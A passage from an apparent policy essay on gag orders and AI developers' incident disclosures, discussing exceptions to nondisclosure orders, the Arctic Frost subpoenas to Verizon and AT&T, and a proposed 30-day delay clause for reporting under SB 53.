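A developer that receives a gag order could ask the judge to add a clause allowing it to describe how its model behaved and how it fixed the problem, as long as it doesn't reveal the demand. There seems to be no published proposal for such a clause. The closest example is the limited permission Google got to tell the *New York Times*'s lawyer about a demand.

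The NDO Fairness Act would let a court name people whom the provider may tell about a demand. This could help a developer speak frankly to a state regulator, but it suits a public report poorly because everyone told this way would have to keep the demand secret. An exception for certain facts would work better than one for certain people. The judge would then not have to vet the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the members could act on a warning without having to keep it secret.

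A prosecutor's strongest objection would be that a harmless-looking description can still alert the suspect. The judge could bar details that identify the suspect's chats, or require the developer to give the prosecutor a few days' warning before it publishes. If developers ask permission to say what the statute already lets them say, a judge might refuse, and other companies' lawyers might conclude that they need permission too. Developers should therefore ask the judge to confirm the order's limits instead.

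Arctic Frost shows the risk of relying on exceptions to gag orders. A federal statute already prohibits court orders that bar a provider for a Senate office from telling that office about a demand for its data. Two of the phone numbers in the subpoenas to Verizon belonged to phones issued by the Senate's Sergeant at Arms. Grassley and colleagues report that Verizon nevertheless thought the gag orders prevented it from telling anyone. They asked Boasberg whether he had known whose records he was keeping secret. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sued Smith in September 2026, alleges that prosecutors hid this from the judge. Since 2024, the Justice Department has required prosecutors to tell the court in such cases, according to Schwager.

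AT&T questioned the legal basis for a subpoena that covered Senator Ted Cruz's records, and prosecutors dropped the demand. Verizon has changed its procedures so that senior staff review requests about lawmakers and challenge gag orders where the law allows, according to the Washington Examiner's *Grassley says secret subpoenas for lawmakers’ call logs undercut congressional protections* (2026). An AI developer would need a similar check, in which the lawyer who receives a warrant asks the safety team whether the requested chats show a failure of the model, because the judge and the prosecutor may not know.

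Congress could make this more reliable by writing the exception into section 2705(b), and the Justice Department could add it to its model order. Then the developer wouldn't have to raise it each time.

### A delay clause with a time limit

Legislators could also let police postpone an incident disclosure for a short, fixed period. SB 53 has no such clause, and nobody seems to have proposed one for AI incidents. The securities rule, with its fixed stages of delay, is a better model than the open-ended police delay in California's breach law.

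A sensible clause might allow disclosure to be delayed for 30 days on a written request from a senior prosecutor, and a judge could renew the delay once for another 30 days. The delay would cover only facts whose disclosure could harm the investigation. The developer would have to disclose the delay once it ended, and could never postpone a warning to people in danger or to a company whose systems were still open to attack.

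The strongest objection is that the clause would create a legal reason for silence that does not exist now. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, and a developer can write one without mentioning a warrant, so the police have little need to delay it. If the clause existed, a developer embarrassed by a failure might encourage a friendly investigator to use it. The objection is convincing for reports to regulators, which should keep their present deadlines. It is weaker for any future law that requires developers to publish incidents or notify affected companies, because publicity can alert a suspect.

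For those disclosures, a formal clause might be better than the detective's phone call it would replace. *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure* (McKinney, 2026) describes a bill that would let people sue officials who coerce AI providers into acting against lawful speech. The bill would also create a public record of officials' communications with providers about what users express. That record would probably not include requests that a developer hold back its own incident report. A delay clause could cover such requests by making them valid only if the official put the request in writing and the developer later published the date of the request.
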